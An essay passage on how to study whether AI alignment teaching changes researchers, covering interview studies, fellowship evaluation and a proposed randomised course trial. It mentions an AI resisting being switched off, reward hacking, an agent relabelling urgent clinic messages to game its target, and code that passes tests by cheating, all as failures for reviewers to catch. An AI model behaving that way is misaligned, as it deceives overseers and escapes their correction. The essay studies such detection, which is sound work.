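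Researchers could check whether the rule changed people's habits by looking at what the same authors wrote where no statement was required. Suppose 5% of their papers at other conferences discussed harm in 2019 and 15% did in 2022, while the share for similar researchers who never submitted to NeurIPS rose from 5% to 12%. The rule could then account for at most about three points of the ten-point rise, because the comparison group's share rose seven points without it.

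*"That's important, but..."* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why a requirement may produce text based on little investigation. The paper reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers about the unintended consequences of their work. The researchers generally thought these consequences were important but rarely examined them. They had no established method for doing so, and academia rewarded quick progress and publications. A course could teach researchers a method, but they would still have to find time to use it under the same pressure to publish quickly.

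### Explaining alignment to 97 researchers

Fewer studies have tried to change practitioners' views of alignment itself. In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates presented arguments to them and asked for their reactions. One argument described the alignment problem, using the example of an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Another was that such a system would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

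Shermohammed and Gates (2023) analysed the conversations in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. They were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Those who rejected the first often said that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, that testing would catch it, or that people have conflicting goals too and society copes. Some worried more about people misusing AI.

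The researchers gave these reasons after hearing the case explained, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain their doubts. Training may still have affected which reasons seemed convincing. Someone who has spent years relying on held-out tests might expect tests to catch a misaligned system. But many people outside machine learning would also expect a company to test its product, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from training.

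Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, whereas the short passages in Field's experiment barely changed anyone's opinion. A discussion in which people can raise objections may work better than a page of text. Or the researchers may have wanted to be polite to an interviewer who had listened to them for an hour. "A lasting effect" could also mean that they now found the arguments weaker. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had talked for an hour about something else.

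Some interviewees who weren't interested in alignment research said they would want to see examples of the problem in current systems. That was a reasonable request in early 2022, and there are now far more examples. Repeating the interviews and showing people transcripts of real agents would help distinguish those who were waiting for evidence from those who wouldn't be persuaded by it.

### Courses full of volunteers

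Some universities teach alignment, and independent programmes such as MATS train people to research it. These programmes tend to judge their success partly by how many alumni later work in the field. Funders can reasonably ask for that figure, but it doesn't show how much a programme changed its participants, because people who apply to an alignment fellowship already care about alignment.

Suppose a fellowship has 50 places, and a year later 40 of its fellows (80%) work on alignment. If 30 of the 50 applicants who narrowly missed a place (60%) also do, the fellowship probably raised the share by about 20 percentage points, not 80. Even that estimate may be too high, since the selectors presumably chose the people they thought most likely to succeed. A programme could get a less biased estimate by choosing at random among applicants it rates about equally.

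Dropouts can also make a course look more effective than it is. In another invented example, 100 people start an online alignment course and rate their concern at 6.0 out of ten on average. The 40 who finish averaged 7.0 at the start and 7.2 at the end. Someone who compares the whole class at the start with the finishers at the end will report a gain of 1.2 points. The finishers gained only 0.2 on average, and the other 1.0 appears because the people who left were less worried to begin with.

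Concern is a doubtful measure of what a course teaches people to notice. An alignment course could raise students' scores on a survey of concern by frightening them, without making them any better at reading an agent's transcript. It could also lower their scores by convincing them that a particular danger was exaggerated, even while teaching them to find real reward hacking. Even a perfect evaluation of volunteers would not show how the same course affects an engineer who took machine learning to get a job and has never thought about alignment. There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned ordinary machine learning students to alignment teaching and then tested what they noticed.

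### A trial that could settle it

Many universities have more applicants for machine learning courses than places. If several of them filled the places by lottery, researchers could compare three groups that began with the same interests:

- Students who lose the lottery and take some other technical course.
- Students who take the ordinary machine learning course.
- Students who take a version that includes alignment. They might train an agent on a flawed reward, watch its score rise, and earn marks for explaining what it has actually learned to do.

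The ordinary course would spend the same number of hours on another technical topic, so that extra work alone couldn't explain a difference.

Everyone would review records of an AI agent's work in the first week, at the end of term and three years later. The records would be written so that people without machine learning training could follow them. The instructions would describe the task as routine quality control and wouldn't mention safety. Some records would contain wrong answers, some would show harm to a particular group of people, and some would show the agent gaming its target, as when the clinic's agent relabels urgent messages. Others would contain no failures, so that a reviewer who flagged everything wouldn't count as perceptive. The people scoring the reviews wouldn't know which course anyone had taken. Afterwards the researchers would point out any failure a student had missed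 and ask the student how serious it was.

If students in the ordinary course became worse than the lottery losers at catching the gamed target, the course would be hindering them. If the two groups did equally well and the students who had studied alignment did better, the ordinary course would only be failing to teach a useful skill. Nearly all the existing research does not distinguish between these possibilities, although only the first would mean that the course left practitioners knowing less about what to look for.

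Three years is long enough for most students to have started work, so the last round should also test what they do about a problem. The researchers could pay participants by the hour to review code, with a bonus for finishing early, and include a change that passes its tests by cheating. Reporting it would take time and cost them the bonus. A graduate who catches the gamed target in the unpaid exercise but lets the cheating change through would be responding to incentives. The lottery losers may well have taken machine learning by then, so the three-year comparison would mainly be between the two versions of the course.

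The trial would need to be large. Suppose 20% of students in the ordinary course catch the gamed target, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 30%. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that size at the usual threshold for significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290 students

If half the students stop answering within three years, each group has to start with about 580, or about 1,740 in all. The study would need more than that, because students who share a teacher tend to give similar answers. Toronto's first study had 842 participants in a single term, so a few large universities together could probably recruit enough. Keeping the agent records up to date would be harder, since a trick that puzzles reviewers in the first year may be in textbooks by the third.
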